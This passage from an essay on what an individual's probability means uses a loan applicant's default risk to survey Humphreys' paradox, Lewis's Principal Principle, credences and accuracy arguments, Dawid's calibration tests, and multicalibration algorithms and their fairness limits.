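The figure of 0.40 is correct as a frequency, because 480 of the 1,200 defaulters had lost their jobs. But a default has no tendency to make someone lose a job months earlier. By the time Alice defaults, she has already either lost her job or kept it, so any chance that she lost it is 0 or 1.

The best reply is that "given" has two meanings. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* points out that in "the chance of heads given a toss", the toss is the set-up that produces the outcome, and a statement about a set-up need not be reversible. In Bayes' theorem, "given" only marks a ratio of two probabilities, which is how Lewis defines conditional chance. Suppose that at the start of the year, an applicant has a chance of 0.12 of defaulting and a chance of 0.048 of losing their job and then defaulting. Dividing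 0.048 by 0.12 gives 0.40, the chance that the applicant loses their job first, given that they default. Both of the original chances concern the future, and their ratio need not be interpreted as a tendency.

Some philosophers do not accept that a reply of this kind is enough. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, finds a version of the paradox in each of four interpretations of conditional propensities. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, argues that a variant also affects Gillies's long-run theory, and that the solution is to stop identifying propensities with probabilities.

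The paradox is only a small problem for the idea that Alice has a chance of default, because that chance concerns the future. It is a bigger problem for scores about facts that are already settled. A model might give a probability of 0.30 that a patient already has a tumour, but the patient's single-case chance of having one is 0 or 1. The score therefore cannot be correct in the sense of matching the patient's true chance, and calling it correct must mean something else.

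### Determinism and higher-level chance

If the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens, Alice was always going to default or always going to repay. Lewis held that every chance is then 0 or 1. Under his Principal Principle, past history and the laws that connect it to chance are both admissible evidence. In a deterministic world they together imply the outcome, so credence given both must be 0 or 1, and the chance must equal that credence. Models A and B would be wrong about every applicant, as they are when a coin toss has settled everyone's outcome in advance.

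Physics may not be deterministic. Lewis counted a coin toss as a real chance process, partly because air resistance depends on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. But randomness among molecules doesn't imply that Alice's chance of default is near 0.30 rather than, say, 0.001 or 0.999.

Loewer has a better defence. He agrees that determinism rules out intermediate tendencies but thinks it allows intermediate best-system chances. Adding a probability distribution over the possible initial states of the universe can make a deterministic system much more informative and only slightly less simple. For example, statistical mechanics follows from Newton's laws, a standard distribution of this kind and the assumption that the early universe had low entropy. The same event can then have a chance of 0.30 at a higher level of description even though the exact positions of all the particles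 determine whether it happens.

Defenders of higher-level chance have to give up Lewis's rule that all past history is admissible, because otherwise his argument implies that every chance is 0 or 1. They also have to say how much detail the right description includes. Dawid has some sympathy for the idea that a coin's probability of heads settles down as we add a sensible amount of detail, well short of tracking every molecule. But he doesn't think we are entitled to assume the same about a particular person's probability of dying within the year.

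Even casino odds can depend on the description. Höltgen cites a device that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built to predict roulette and used successfully in casinos in the 1960s. For anyone without the device, the usual odds were still the best available. But if the usual odds count as the true chance for that reason, the true chance depends on what someone is able to know.

### Which conditions produce the outcome

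On the propensity view, Alice's single-case chance comes from her whole situation, so there is no need to decide which group to place her in, as there was on the frequency view. But nobody knows her whole situation, and it will never recur. Devanesan makes this point against using Lewis's Principle in medicine, asking how often anyone can take account of the complete history of the world.

In practice, someone has to list the conditions that generate the outcome and then look at other people who share them. This is easy for a hundred throws of the same die, but patients differ in ways that matter, and doctors may not know how those differences combine. Devanesan imagines a patient who takes two drugs whose effects doctors know only separately. Together the drugs might help more than either does alone, cancel each other out or do harm, and doctors can't tell which from the rates for the separate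 drugs. They still couldn't tell if the number were called a credence, as the philosopher Jonathan Fuller prefers.

*The propensity theory* (2007) proposes to solve both this problem and Humphreys's by restating the theory with causal models, which represent what depends on what. The lender would then list the causes of default and ignore features that are only correlated with it. This seems a sensible way to shorten the list, but if the list omits any cause that matters in Alice's case, the result is again an average over people who differ from her.

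### Measuring one person's chance

Gillies objects that statements about single-case propensities are untestable and therefore "metaphysical rather than scientific". Lewis's work contains the best reply, which is that outcomes are evidence about chances just as they are about other hypotheses. If n people each have the same chance h of defaulting, independently of one another, the chance that exactly k of them default is

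$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\,h^{k}(1-h)^{n-k} .$$

Model A gave 1,000 people a probability of 0.30, and 300 of them defaulted. By this formula, that result is about 600 times more probable if everyone's chance was 0.30 than if it was 0.25. Unless the lender had strong reasons to expect 0.25, the result should be enough to conclude that the chance was 0.30.

But the calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance. Physicists have good reason to assume this about radium atoms, but nobody has a comparable theory of borrowers. Suppose half the group had a chance of 0.10 and the other half 0.50. The probability of exactly 300 defaults would be about 3%, as it would be if everyone's chance were 0.30. So the result barely helps the lender decide whether Alice's own chance was 0.10, 0.30 or 0.50.

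Repeating the trial with the same person may not help either, because the person can change. Dawid imagines that Karl can resit his statistics exam as often as he likes, and that each pass makes him more confident and each failure less so. He models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. Each attempt is a random draw from the urn, after which the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Karl's chance of passing the first attempt is 1/2, but his pass rate over many attempts is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1, so someone who watched him pass 80% of the time would learn nothing about his chance on the first attempt.

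If Alice does have a single-case chance, she and the lender have a definite fact to disagree about. Model A's 0.30 and model B's 0.10 could both be correct as group averages, but at least one must be wrong about her chance on the day she applied. The lender cannot tell which from its records.

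## The epistemic view, on which a probability is relative to evidence or method

A doctor's probability of 0.30 that a patient already has a tumour makes sense as a summary of what the doctor knows, even though it can't be a chance. On the epistemic view, every probability about a person likewise expresses how strongly someone's information, or some method of prediction, points to an outcome. A loan officer, Alice's sister and model A may then have different probabilities for the same default, and people who hold the view disagree about what could make one of those probabilities wrong.

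### Personal probability

In the simplest version, a probability is a credence, somebody's degree of belief. Dawid explains it as the odds at which that person would bet. A loan officer who would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if Alice defaults has a credence of 0.30 that she will. Anyone forced to bet must come up with such a number, so nobody has to discover it.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti required only that credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.30 that Alice will default and 0.90 that she will repay. The officer would then pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if she defaults and 90 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if she repays. Only one ticket can win, so the officer is certain to lose 20 cents. Coherent credences never lead to a sure loss of this kind, but they can still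 be absurd. Devanesan points out that someone can coherently be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they are 1% confident that it won't.

Coherence restricts credences about many people more than credences about one. Suppose the officer knows nothing that distinguishes the borrowers who share Alice's occupation and postcode, and so thinks a given number of defaults is equally likely to occur in any order. De Finetti proved that the officer must then be certain that the default rate would approach some limit if the sequence of borrowers never ended. An officer who learned that limit would have to adopt it as the credence that each borrower will default. Someone who starts from bets about individuals can therefore accept much of the frequency view.

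But the officer doesn't know the limit, and coherence doesn't determine what the officer should expect before seeing the records. Of the 25 people in this group, 5 defaulted. An officer who began by considering every limiting rate equally likely would now have a credence of (5 + 1)/(25 + 2), or 0.22, that the next borrower will default. A colleague who began by expecting a rate of 12%, as firmly as if it came from ten earlier borrowers, would have a credence of (5 + 1.2)/(25 + 10), or 0.18. With a cutoff of 0.20, the officer would reject Alice and the colleague would lend to her. If 500 of 2,500 people had defaulted, the two credences would have differed by less than 0.001.

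Most defenders of personal probability add the rule that, after you learn E, your credence in X should equal your earlier credence in X given E. Suppose an officer's credences match the lender's figures for job loss and default. On learning that an applicant has defaulted, the officer should then have a credence of 0.40 that the applicant lost their job first. That 0.40 was puzzling as a propensity because it ran from a later event to an earlier one, but a credence can be about the past.

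### Grading a credence by its accuracy

Avoiding a sure loss is a practical reason to avoid incoherence. The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew looked for a reason based only on truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the resulting arguments. The ideal credence is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, and a credence is better the closer it is to that ideal. One common measure of error squares the gap between each credence and its ideal value, as the Brier score does, and adds up the squares. Here are the errors for four pairs of credences about Alice.

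| Credence in default | Credence in repayment | Error if she repays | Error if she defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The pair in the top row is incoherent, and the pair below it is more accurate whatever Alice does. More generally, a theorem shows that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. It also shows that no set is more accurate than a coherent one in every case. The theorem holds for the squared gap and for every other continuous measure of accuracy on which people with coherent credences expect their own to be the most accurate.

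Suppose that Alice repays. Model A's 0.30 was then less accurate than model B's 0.10, and a score of 0.01 would have been more accurate than either. But that doesn't make 0.30 unreasonable. It would have been the more accurate of the two models' scores if she had defaulted, and nobody knew beforehand which she would do. Under the accuracy argument, credences are irrational only if some alternative would have been more accurate whether she repaid or defaulted, which anyone could have worked out in advance.

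So far the argument makes no use of evidence, and Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued that it can conflict with evidence. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Your credence is 0.7 in heads and, incoherently, 0.6 in tails. The obvious correction is to lower the 0.6 to 0.3, but this makes your credences less accurate if the coin lands tails. Every pair of credences that is more accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails has a credence in heads that differs from the known chance of 0.7. The philosopher Christopher Meacham explains that this objection matters because the appeal of the accuracy approach is the prospect of deriving all the rules for credences from the single goal of having accurate beliefs.

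Pettigrew gives another accuracy argument for matching credences to known chances. He rules out any credences for which some alternative is more accurate, on average, under every chance distribution that might be the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this does not explain why chances deserve such deference. Even if the argument works for the coin, a credit file does not list chances, so the lender still has to decide how much a missed payment should count.

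### What the evidence supports

On the evidential version, a score is correct if it matches how strongly the information base supports the outcome, regardless of what anyone believes. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw this support as something like a logical relation. On this version, being 99% confident that the sun will explode is a mistake even if that confidence is coherent, and so is a score of 0.30 that depends on a clerk's error in Alice's file.

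The correct score for a person depends on the information used. Suppose model A gave 1,000 people a score of 0.30. Of the 200 who have just lost their jobs, 140 go on to default, as do 160 of the other 800. Alice's score should be 0.30 if the lender knows only her file, 0.70 if it also knows that she lost her job, and 0.20 if it knows that she kept it. Dawid points out that well-calibrated scores based on more information will vary around those based on less, with the same average. He adds that intermediate scores therefore make sense even in a deterministic world, where complete information would turn every score into 0 or 1. But a lender that has more information should use it.

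The score based on two pieces of information together need not lie between the scores based on each alone. Suppose one analyst sees only Alice's bank statements, another sees only her employment history, and each raises her probability of default from the overall rate of 0.12 to 0.30. Each record roughly triples the odds of default, from 0.14 to 0.43. If the two records are unrelated among defaulters and among repayers, both together raise the odds to about 1.35, which is a probability of 0.57. Averaging the analysts' scores would give 0.30.

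Philosophers disagree about whether an information base always supports exactly one probability. The Uniqueness Thesis says that it does, and those who reject the thesis are called permissivists. If permissivists are right, the officers with credences of 0.22 and 0.18 may both be reasonable, even though they make opposite decisions about Alice. If the Uniqueness Thesis is true, at least one of them is mistaken, but Dawid sees no routine way to calculate which number the evidence supports.

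### Credences about patients

Medicine has its own debate about this. The Mayo Clinic has a chart to help patients decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. According to the chart, of 100 people at low risk, 3 would have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and 2 would with it. Doctors commonly tell such a patient that their own risk is 3% and that a statin would lower it to 2%.

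Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that doctors who talk this way treat the risk as a propensity, because they think the drug changes something in the patient and not just someone's beliefs. He doubts that clinical studies can support this. Heart attacks may not be chancy events at all. Even if they are, an average may be far from one patient's propensity, because rates of heart attack or stroke range from under 1% to over 50% in common groups of patients. We could find the propensity of a hundred-sided die by examining the die itself. A study is more like counting the coloured balls in an urn before drawing one, from which we learn nothing specific to the ball drawn.

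Fuller proposes that we read the 3% as the credence a doctor ought to have on the evidence. With H for a heart attack within ten years and E for the studies,

$$C(H\mid E,\ \text{untreated})=0.03,\qquad C(H\mid E,\ \text{treated})=0.02 .$$

The doctor can then compare the two credences without assuming that a statin saves exactly one person in 100, since the trials would have had the same result if it prevented three heart attacks and caused two for every 100 people. Differences between patients also matter less on this reading, because the credence is meant to reflect that the doctor doesn't know where a patient falls in the range.

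In reply to Fuller, Devanesan objects that a doctor still has to choose which patients' outcomes to use. He agrees that 3% is the rational credence if the doctor knows only the group's rate, but the doctor may also know that the patient has diabetes, smokes or is an athlete. Fuller welcomes the larger role his proposal gives to clinical judgement, but Devanesan worries that judgement without clear constraints could justify almost any number.

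Fuller had already conceded part of this, since he ends by saying that a credence based on a group's rate still doesn't reflect facts particular to the patient. Devanesan seems to go too far in holding that there is no rational credence when nobody knows how two relevant factors interact. A doctor in that position might still have good reason to rule out 0.001 and 0.9, and could have a range of credences instead of one, though a range may not settle whether to prescribe the drug. The problem is still open for Fuller too. The announcement of his April 2026 talk, UC Irvine's *Epidemiological Medicine* (2026), lists applying population results to individual patients among the puzzles this style of medicine has created.

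### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, rather than a number that the evidence supports. Someone describes the situation, leaving out almost everything, and then applies a model that turns the description into a number. Weather forecasters measure temperature and air pressure but ignore GDP, and then run a simulation. A gambler describes a die as symmetrical and divides one by the number of faces. Both could have chosen a different description or model, and Höltgen holds that there are no true probabilities for them to uncover.

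This goes further than Hájek's proposal that every probability is conditional on something. Höltgen objects that even a fixed description of a person doesn't determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different rates for the same kind of person. Similarly, the lender got 0.20 by counting defaults and 0.30 by logistic regression, using Alice's occupation and postcode both times.

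Without true probabilities, something else has to make some scores better than others. For Höltgen it is how useful they are for making decisions, which depends on a finite form of calibration. The scores of d people are calibrated on that set if they add up to the number of people who have the outcome:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i=\sum_{i=1}^{d}y_i .$$

Ordinary calibration applies this test separately to the people at each score. Höltgen allows it to be applied to any finite set of people, even one in which everyone has a different score.

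Suppose the lender ignores its cutoff and makes five loans of the same size. It gains $100 from each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default, so its predicted gain from a borrower with score p is 100 − 400p dollars.

| Borrower | Score | Predicted gain | Outcome | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.30 | −20 | repays | 100 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 60 | repays | 100 |
| Carol | 0.10 | 60 | repays | 100 |
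| Dan | 0.20 | 20 | defaults | −300 |
| Eve | 0.30 | −20 | repays | 100 |
| Total | 1.00 | 100 | 1 default | 100 |

The predicted gain is wrong for every borrower but right in total. Every default costs the lender the same amount, so the total would have been the same if Alice had defaulted instead of Dan. To predict its total gain, the lender needs to know only how many people will default, and the calibrated scores add up to that number.

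Höltgen proves a general version of this. Let $u_i(1)$ be the value to the decision maker if person i has the outcome and $u_i(0)$ the value if not. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[y_i u_i(1)+(1-y_i)u_i(0)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[p_i u_i(1)+(1-p_i)u_i(0)\big],$$

provided that the scores are calibrated on every set of people with the same $u_i(1)$ and on every set with the same $u_i(0)$. The left side is the total utility the decision maker actually gets, and the right side is the total expected utility. If two policies both meet the condition, the one with the higher expected total will actually do better. This justifies maximising expected utility without assuming that anyone has a true probability.

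The condition is demanding when stakes differ. If Alice's loan were ten times as large, with ten times the gain or loss, the predicted total would be −80 dollars, but the actual total would be 1,000 dollars if only Dan defaulted and −2,600 dollars if only Alice did. The five scores still add up to 1, but Alice is now the only borrower with her stakes, and her score of 0.30 can't be calibrated because the default rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1. The condition is also demanding when the lender wants to compare every possible policy. To predict the results of all 32 ways to accept or reject five applicants, the lender would need a score of 1 for everyone who defaults and 0 for everyone who repays.

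Calibration on a set does not make the scores good. A model that gave Alice a score of 1 and the other four people scores of 0 would also predict one default and a gain of 100 dollars, but it would pick the wrong person.

A lender can't know in advance that its scores for new applicants will be calibrated, but a record of calibrated scores is some evidence. Höltgen calculates that if a method's scores are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 people would show an average error below 0.05. This result helps the lender only if its new applicants are like its old ones.

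Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. That may satisfy a lender with thousands of loans, but Alice has reason to care about a set that contains only her.

### Angelina Jolie's 87%

Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat the 87% rate of breast cancer among carriers as her own risk, but he doesn't answer directly. Höltgen says they were right, but adds that her risk, like every probability, depended on a model and was not an objective fact.

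Dawid and Höltgen both deny that objective individual risks exist. To assess a prisoner's risk of violence, Dawid would consider everything he knew about the prisoner, decide at what odds he would bet, and let others judge him by how his forecasts turned out over many cases. He and Höltgen differ mainly in what justifies applying the group's rate to Jolie. Dawid requires a judgement that nothing known about her distinguishes her from the other carriers, while Höltgen requires only that the method be calibrated on the sets that matter.

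The 87% looks doubtful even by Höltgen's criterion, because it was apparently the top of the range on the genetics company's website. Doctors who gave every carrier the highest figure would predict more cancers than occur, unless the rate was that high in every group of carriers.

Höltgen also concedes that his justification is weaker for rare, grave decisions. His example is choosing a treatment for breast cancer, where he says it seems too much to hope for calibration on so few cases. It may not even make sense to measure the outcomes of such a choice as numerical utilities. A doctor who advises hundreds of carriers can expect many errors to cancel out, but Jolie had to decide only once. Höltgen thinks a method's good record still gives such a patient some reason, though perhaps a small one, to rely on its prediction. He adds that more caution may be sensible than in everyday decisions.

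One way to be cautious is to replace each score with a range. If the five borrowers' scores could each be off by 0.10 in either direction, the lender should expect between 0.5 and 1.5 defaults and a total between −100 and 300 dollars. A cautious lender would plan for the 100-dollar loss. Peirce gave a different answer to the problem of deciding only once, holding in 1878 that reasoning from probabilities requires people to care about the whole community's fate and not only their own. A health service could reason like that more easily than a patient.

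### Whether a probability claim can be true or known

If probabilities depend on information, it isn't obvious what would make "Alice will probably repay" true. The philosopher Seth Yalcin concludes that someone who says this expresses a state of mind and doesn't describe their evidence. That state can be reasonable or unreasonable, but it isn't true or false in the way that "Alice repaid" is. If the sentence described the speaker's evidence, an officer who said it wouldn't contradict a colleague who had seen different records and said "she probably won't", although they seem to disagree. Yalcin noticed another difficulty with that reading. We can suppose that Alice will repay even though the officer's evidence points to default, but it makes no sense to suppose that Alice will repay and probably won't.

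On John MacFarlane's view, whether a probability claim is true depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. "Alice will probably default" can be true when the officer assesses it in January and false when someone who knows she repaid assesses it in December. The officer may still have been reasonable to say it. This view fits how people talk about failed forecasts, but it seems to imply that anyone who knows the outcomes should call every score other than 0 or 1 false, even those of a perfectly calibrated model.

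Sarah Moss argues that a credence can be knowledge. A lender could know that Alice is 30% likely to default, much as it could know her address. But besides having an accurate group rate, it would have to rule out the relevant possibility that Alice is an exception to the group. Moss thinks people often have a moral duty to keep that possibility in mind when they judge someone by statistics. A lender that had looked only at Alice's postcode might therefore not know that she was 28% likely to default, even if it had counted the defaults there correctly.

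## Multicalibration, or being right on average in many groups at once

A lender that checks its scores only against the default rate in Alice's postcode may be badly wrong about people in her occupation. The natural remedy is to check the scores against many groups at once. Dawid studied such checks in the 1980s and found that, in one sense, only one set of probabilities can pass the strictest of them.

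### Dawid's tests

Dawid's main example is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening. The weakest test, overall calibration, requires the average forecast over a long period to match the share of days on which it rains. Ordinary calibration groups the days by forecast and applies the same test to each group. A forecaster who always says 50% passes both tests in a place where it rains every second day.

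This forecaster fails subset calibration, which lets a tester pick any subset of days, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the weather or on the forecaster's information. It always rains on odd-numbered days, but the forecasts for those days still average 50%. Information-based calibration also lets the tester choose days using everything the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days.

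Dawid considers these tests fair because a forecaster with coherent probabilities must be certain that their own forecasts will pass them all in the long run. If the forecasts fail, something the forecaster was certain of has not happened, which discredits the forecasts even if nobody knows the true probabilities.

Dawid calls forecasts valid if they use only a given information base and pass every test based on that information. Suppose we know only which of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide's nine categories each prisoner falls into. A valid forecast for each prisoner must then equal the rate of reoffending in their category.

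### Agreement in the limit

In 1982 Dawid proved that any two valid sets of forecasts with the same information base must eventually agree, because the gap between them shrinks towards zero as the days go by. Suppose instead that one forecaster's probability of rain was at least 0.1 higher than the other's on infinitely many days. A tester with the same information could pick out those days in advance, since both forecasts depend on nothing else. The share of those days with rain would have to match both forecasters' averages, which is impossible if the averages differ by at least 0.1. (The Reconcile procedure later applied a similar idea to finite data.)

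Dawid's 1985 version uses computability theory to define which forecasts and tests count. As Roth and colleagues summarise it, if a computer program can generate forecasts that are calibrated on every group a program could pick out, those forecasts are unique in the limit. This holds even in the world where a coin toss has settled each applicant's outcome in advance. With an endless line of applicants, a probability of 1/2 for everyone is essentially the only computable forecast that passes. The list of who got heads would be a perfect forecast, but no program can generate it.

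The theorem doesn't determine Alice's probability. The tests depend only on what happens in the long run, so a valid set of scores for an endless line of borrowers would still pass every test if the first 10,000 scores were changed to anything at all. Those 10,000 could cover all of the lender's applicants. The same is true of the first 10 million scores, which could cover all of a larger lender's applicants. Dawid accepts that he therefore can't attach a definitive risk to any single person. Höltgen objects that the 1985 definition also assumes that the averages converge, which essentially presupposes objective frequencies.

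The theorem doesn't supply the forecasts either. Valid forecasts may not exist, and no method can guarantee them for every possible sequence of weather. Suppose it stays dry whenever a method gives rain a probability of 50% or more, and rains otherwise. Either the dry days or the wet days must then be infinite in number, and the method's forecasts for those days are wrong on average.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

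Anyone with finite data has to settle for fewer tests and approximate answers. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this to prevent a kind of discrimination. A lender could give everyone in a poor community that community's average risk of default. The scores would be calibrated for the community but unfair to members who were very likely to repay.

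The proposal starts with a list of groups, chosen in advance. Write S for a group on the list and α for a small tolerance, such as 0.05. Multiaccuracy requires the average score in every listed group to be close to the observed rate:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-p(x)\mid x\in S\,]\,\big|\le\alpha .$$

Multicalibration requires this at every score v that the model uses:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p(x)=v,\ x\in S\,]-v\,\big|\le\alpha .$$

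The exact definition exempts a fraction α of each group, because sometimes only a few members of a group have a particular score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also use true probabilities instead of outcomes, but in large groups the two versions are nearly the same. Gopalan and Hu describe an equivalent definition based on whether certain tests can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

Suppose Alice also applies to a bigger lender, whose model gives a score of 0.40 to her and 999 other people. 400 of these 1,000 people default, so the score is calibrated. But 500 of the 1,000, including Alice, rent their homes, and 250 of those renters (50%) default, compared with 150 of the 500 owners (30%). The score is therefore 0.10 too low for renters and 0.10 too high for owners, so the model is not multicalibrated if renters are one of the listed groups.

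Multiaccuracy can miss an error like this. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to another 500 renters, of whom 300 default. All 1,000 renters then have an average score of 0.55, and 550 of them default, so the errors at the two scores cancel out. Multicalibration requires the model to be right at 0.40 and at 0.70 separately, and the model is wrong at both.

### Finding and correcting the errors

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces multicalibrated scores. It gives everyone a starting score of 0.5 and divides the range of possible scores into narrow bands. Then it searches for a listed group and a band where the average score differs too much from the observed rate, skipping any combination with too few people. When it finds one, it shifts those people's scores by the size of the gap and searches again. It stops when no such combination is left.

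The same steps can correct an existing model, such as the bigger lender's. The algorithm might first find the renters at 0.40 and raise their predictions to 0.50. That leaves 500 owners at 0.40, of whom only 30% default, so the model is no longer calibrated overall. If "everyone" is on the list of groups, the algorithm finds this error too and lowers the owners' predictions to 0.30. If other people already had predictions of 0.50, the algorithm also has to check them again together with the renters.

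Since one correction can create another error, it may seem that the algorithm could run for ever. It can't, because every correction reduces the total squared error. If the scores of m people are too low by δ on average, adding δ to each of them reduces the total by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-p_i)^2-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-p_i-\delta)^2=2\delta\cdot m\delta-m\delta^2=m\delta^2 .$$

Raising the 500 renters' scores by 0.10 reduces the total squared error by 5, and lowering the owners' scores by 0.10 reduces it by another 5. The Brier score for the 1,000 people falls from 0.240 to 0.230. If a shift would take someone's score below 0 or above 1, the algorithm sets the score to 0 or 1, which reduces the error further.

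The Brier score starts at 0.25 if everyone has a score of 0.5, and it can't fall below 0. Suppose every correction changes the scores of at least 1% of the people by at least 0.05. Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. This maximum doesn't depend on how many groups are on the list.

A longer list of groups can take longer to search. If a lender records 30 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, it can define 438,480 groups by choosing four facts and a yes or no for each. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but checking them one by one takes time proportional to the number itself. Some kinds of list can be searched faster, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method is fast for every list.

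Correcting a model this way reduces its accuracy only slightly if the tolerance is small, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any large change to the scores is an improvement. But the algorithm bases its corrections on data, so it can overfit.

In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) analyse a method already used at web scale. It fits decision trees that take the current score as an input, so the trees can find badly scored groups without anyone listing them. They prove an upper limit on the error in the training data, and this limit halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In their experiments, however, the method worked well on new data only when training stopped early. The method also doesn't give Alice a list of named groups in which she could look for her own.

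### What Alice gains

Suppose the bigger lender corrects its model and Alice's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. In any large enough listed group she belongs to, about half the members with her score default, which calibration alone couldn't guarantee. The lender can also put both her occupation and her postcode on the list, so it no longer has to choose between them.

This does not make her score unique. At the original lender, the default rate is 12% in Alice's occupation and 28% in her postcode. Suppose the groups on the list are everyone, people in her occupation and people in her postcode, and the tolerance is 0.05. The lender could use either of these two models.

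| Applicants | Number | Default rate | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 975 | 11.8% | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Postcode only | 775 | 28.3% | 0.283 | 0.280 |
| Both, including Alice | 25 | 20.0% | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| Neither | 8,225 | 10.5% | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Model C gives everyone in the occupation 0.12, which is right on average. In the postcode, it is wrong only about the 25 people who belong to both groups, few enough to fall within the 5% that the definition exempts. Model D gives everyone in the postcode 0.28. In the occupation, it is wrong only about the same 25 people, who are again exempt. Both models are multicalibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.20, Alice gets the loan under model C and not under model D.

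The lender could add the 25 people to the list. If they all had the same score, that score would then have to be between 0.15 and 0.25, which still doesn't settle whether Alice gets the loan.

Multicalibration also guarantees nothing about groups not on the list. If the list leaves out people who have just lost their jobs, a model's predictions for them can be far too optimistic even if the model is multicalibrated.

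### Groups of one

Extending the list to include each person as a separate group would remove these gaps. Exact multicalibration would then determine everyone's probability. The average probability of default in a group that contains only Alice is Alice's own, so her score would have to equal it.

Roth and colleagues accept this but point out that approximating such a model from data would require observing many people with every possible record. Estimating one rate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 people. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion records, so most records would belong to one borrower or to nobody. For a record with one borrower, the observed rate is just that person's outcome, so matching it would not help predict outcomes for new applicants.

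### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Many writers on fairness value calibration within groups because, as the philosopher Brian Hedden puts it, the scores then "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Lily Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups. In her example, a model gives a risk score of 8, meaning 80%, to people in eight groups of equal size. These are the rates at which those people have the outcome, by group.

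| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 60% | 100% |
| White, aged 35 | 60% | 100% |
| White, aged 20 | 70% | 90% |
| All | 67.5% | 92.5% |

Among people who score 8, the rate is 80% for Black people, for white people and at each age, so the model is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8, which corresponds to a rate of 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% by all three. Jamal, a Black man of 35, also has an 8. Whether his score means the same as Emily's depends on the classification, and we can't use calibration to decide which classification to use.

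Even with sex added to the list, Emily's score could differ from the 70% that anyone who knew her race, age and sex would expect. If the list has these as three separate groupings and the tolerance is 0.03, the algorithm could stop after giving all the women 0.675 and all the men 0.925, because every listed group would be within 0.025 of its score. Listing all eight combinations of race, age and sex would raise Emily's score to 0.70, but adding another fact, such as whether she has a disability, could change it again.

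Hu accepts that longer lists of groups can make predictions more accurate, but denies that this makes a score mean the same thing for each person. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because if a model makes any errors, we can form a group from the people it is wrong about.

The objection seems right if a score is supposed to have one meaning whatever else we know about the person. The point about perfect predictors is less damaging, because nobody can identify the people a model is wrong about until the outcomes are known. Dawid's tests exclude groups chosen by looking at the outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exclude them too, because a group that did better than its scores implied may have been lucky. They require a model to be calibrated only on groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand.

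Multicalibration can therefore support a weaker claim. If the list includes all eight combinations of race, age and sex, anyone who knows only those facts about Emily has no reason to revise her score of 0.70. To someone with only that information, her score means the same as a 0.70 given to a person in any of the other seven groups. As on the epistemic view, the score's meaning depends on the information base.

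### Weaker standards

Multicalibration is demanding, so researchers have asked how much a weaker standard can achieve. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) compares multicalibration with multiaccuracy and with calibrated multiaccuracy, which adds ordinary calibration over the whole population. The paper shows that a multiaccurate model's scores can be useless on their own.

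| Borrowers | Score | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 1 | 250 | 125 |
| Renters | 0.5 | 250 | 250 |
| Owners | 0.5 | 250 | 0 |
| Owners | 0 | 250 | 125 |

The average score matches the default rate among renters (0.75) and among owners (0.25). But half of the people at every score default, so anyone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess. Predicting that renters will default and owners will repay would be right 75% of the time.

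This can't happen if the model is also calibrated. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that predicting default whenever the score is above 0.5 is then right at least as often as the best rule on the list. They add that calibrated multiaccuracy is easy to achieve with standard software, because common methods of fitting a model already produce some form of multiaccuracy and a separate step can calibrate the scores.

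*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) work out how much data these standards need. In the results below, ε is the error that the lender is willing to accept. The results are for lists of moderate length and leave out factors that grow much more slowly than those shown.

| Standard | Data needed grows like | Data needed to halve the error |
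|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times as much |
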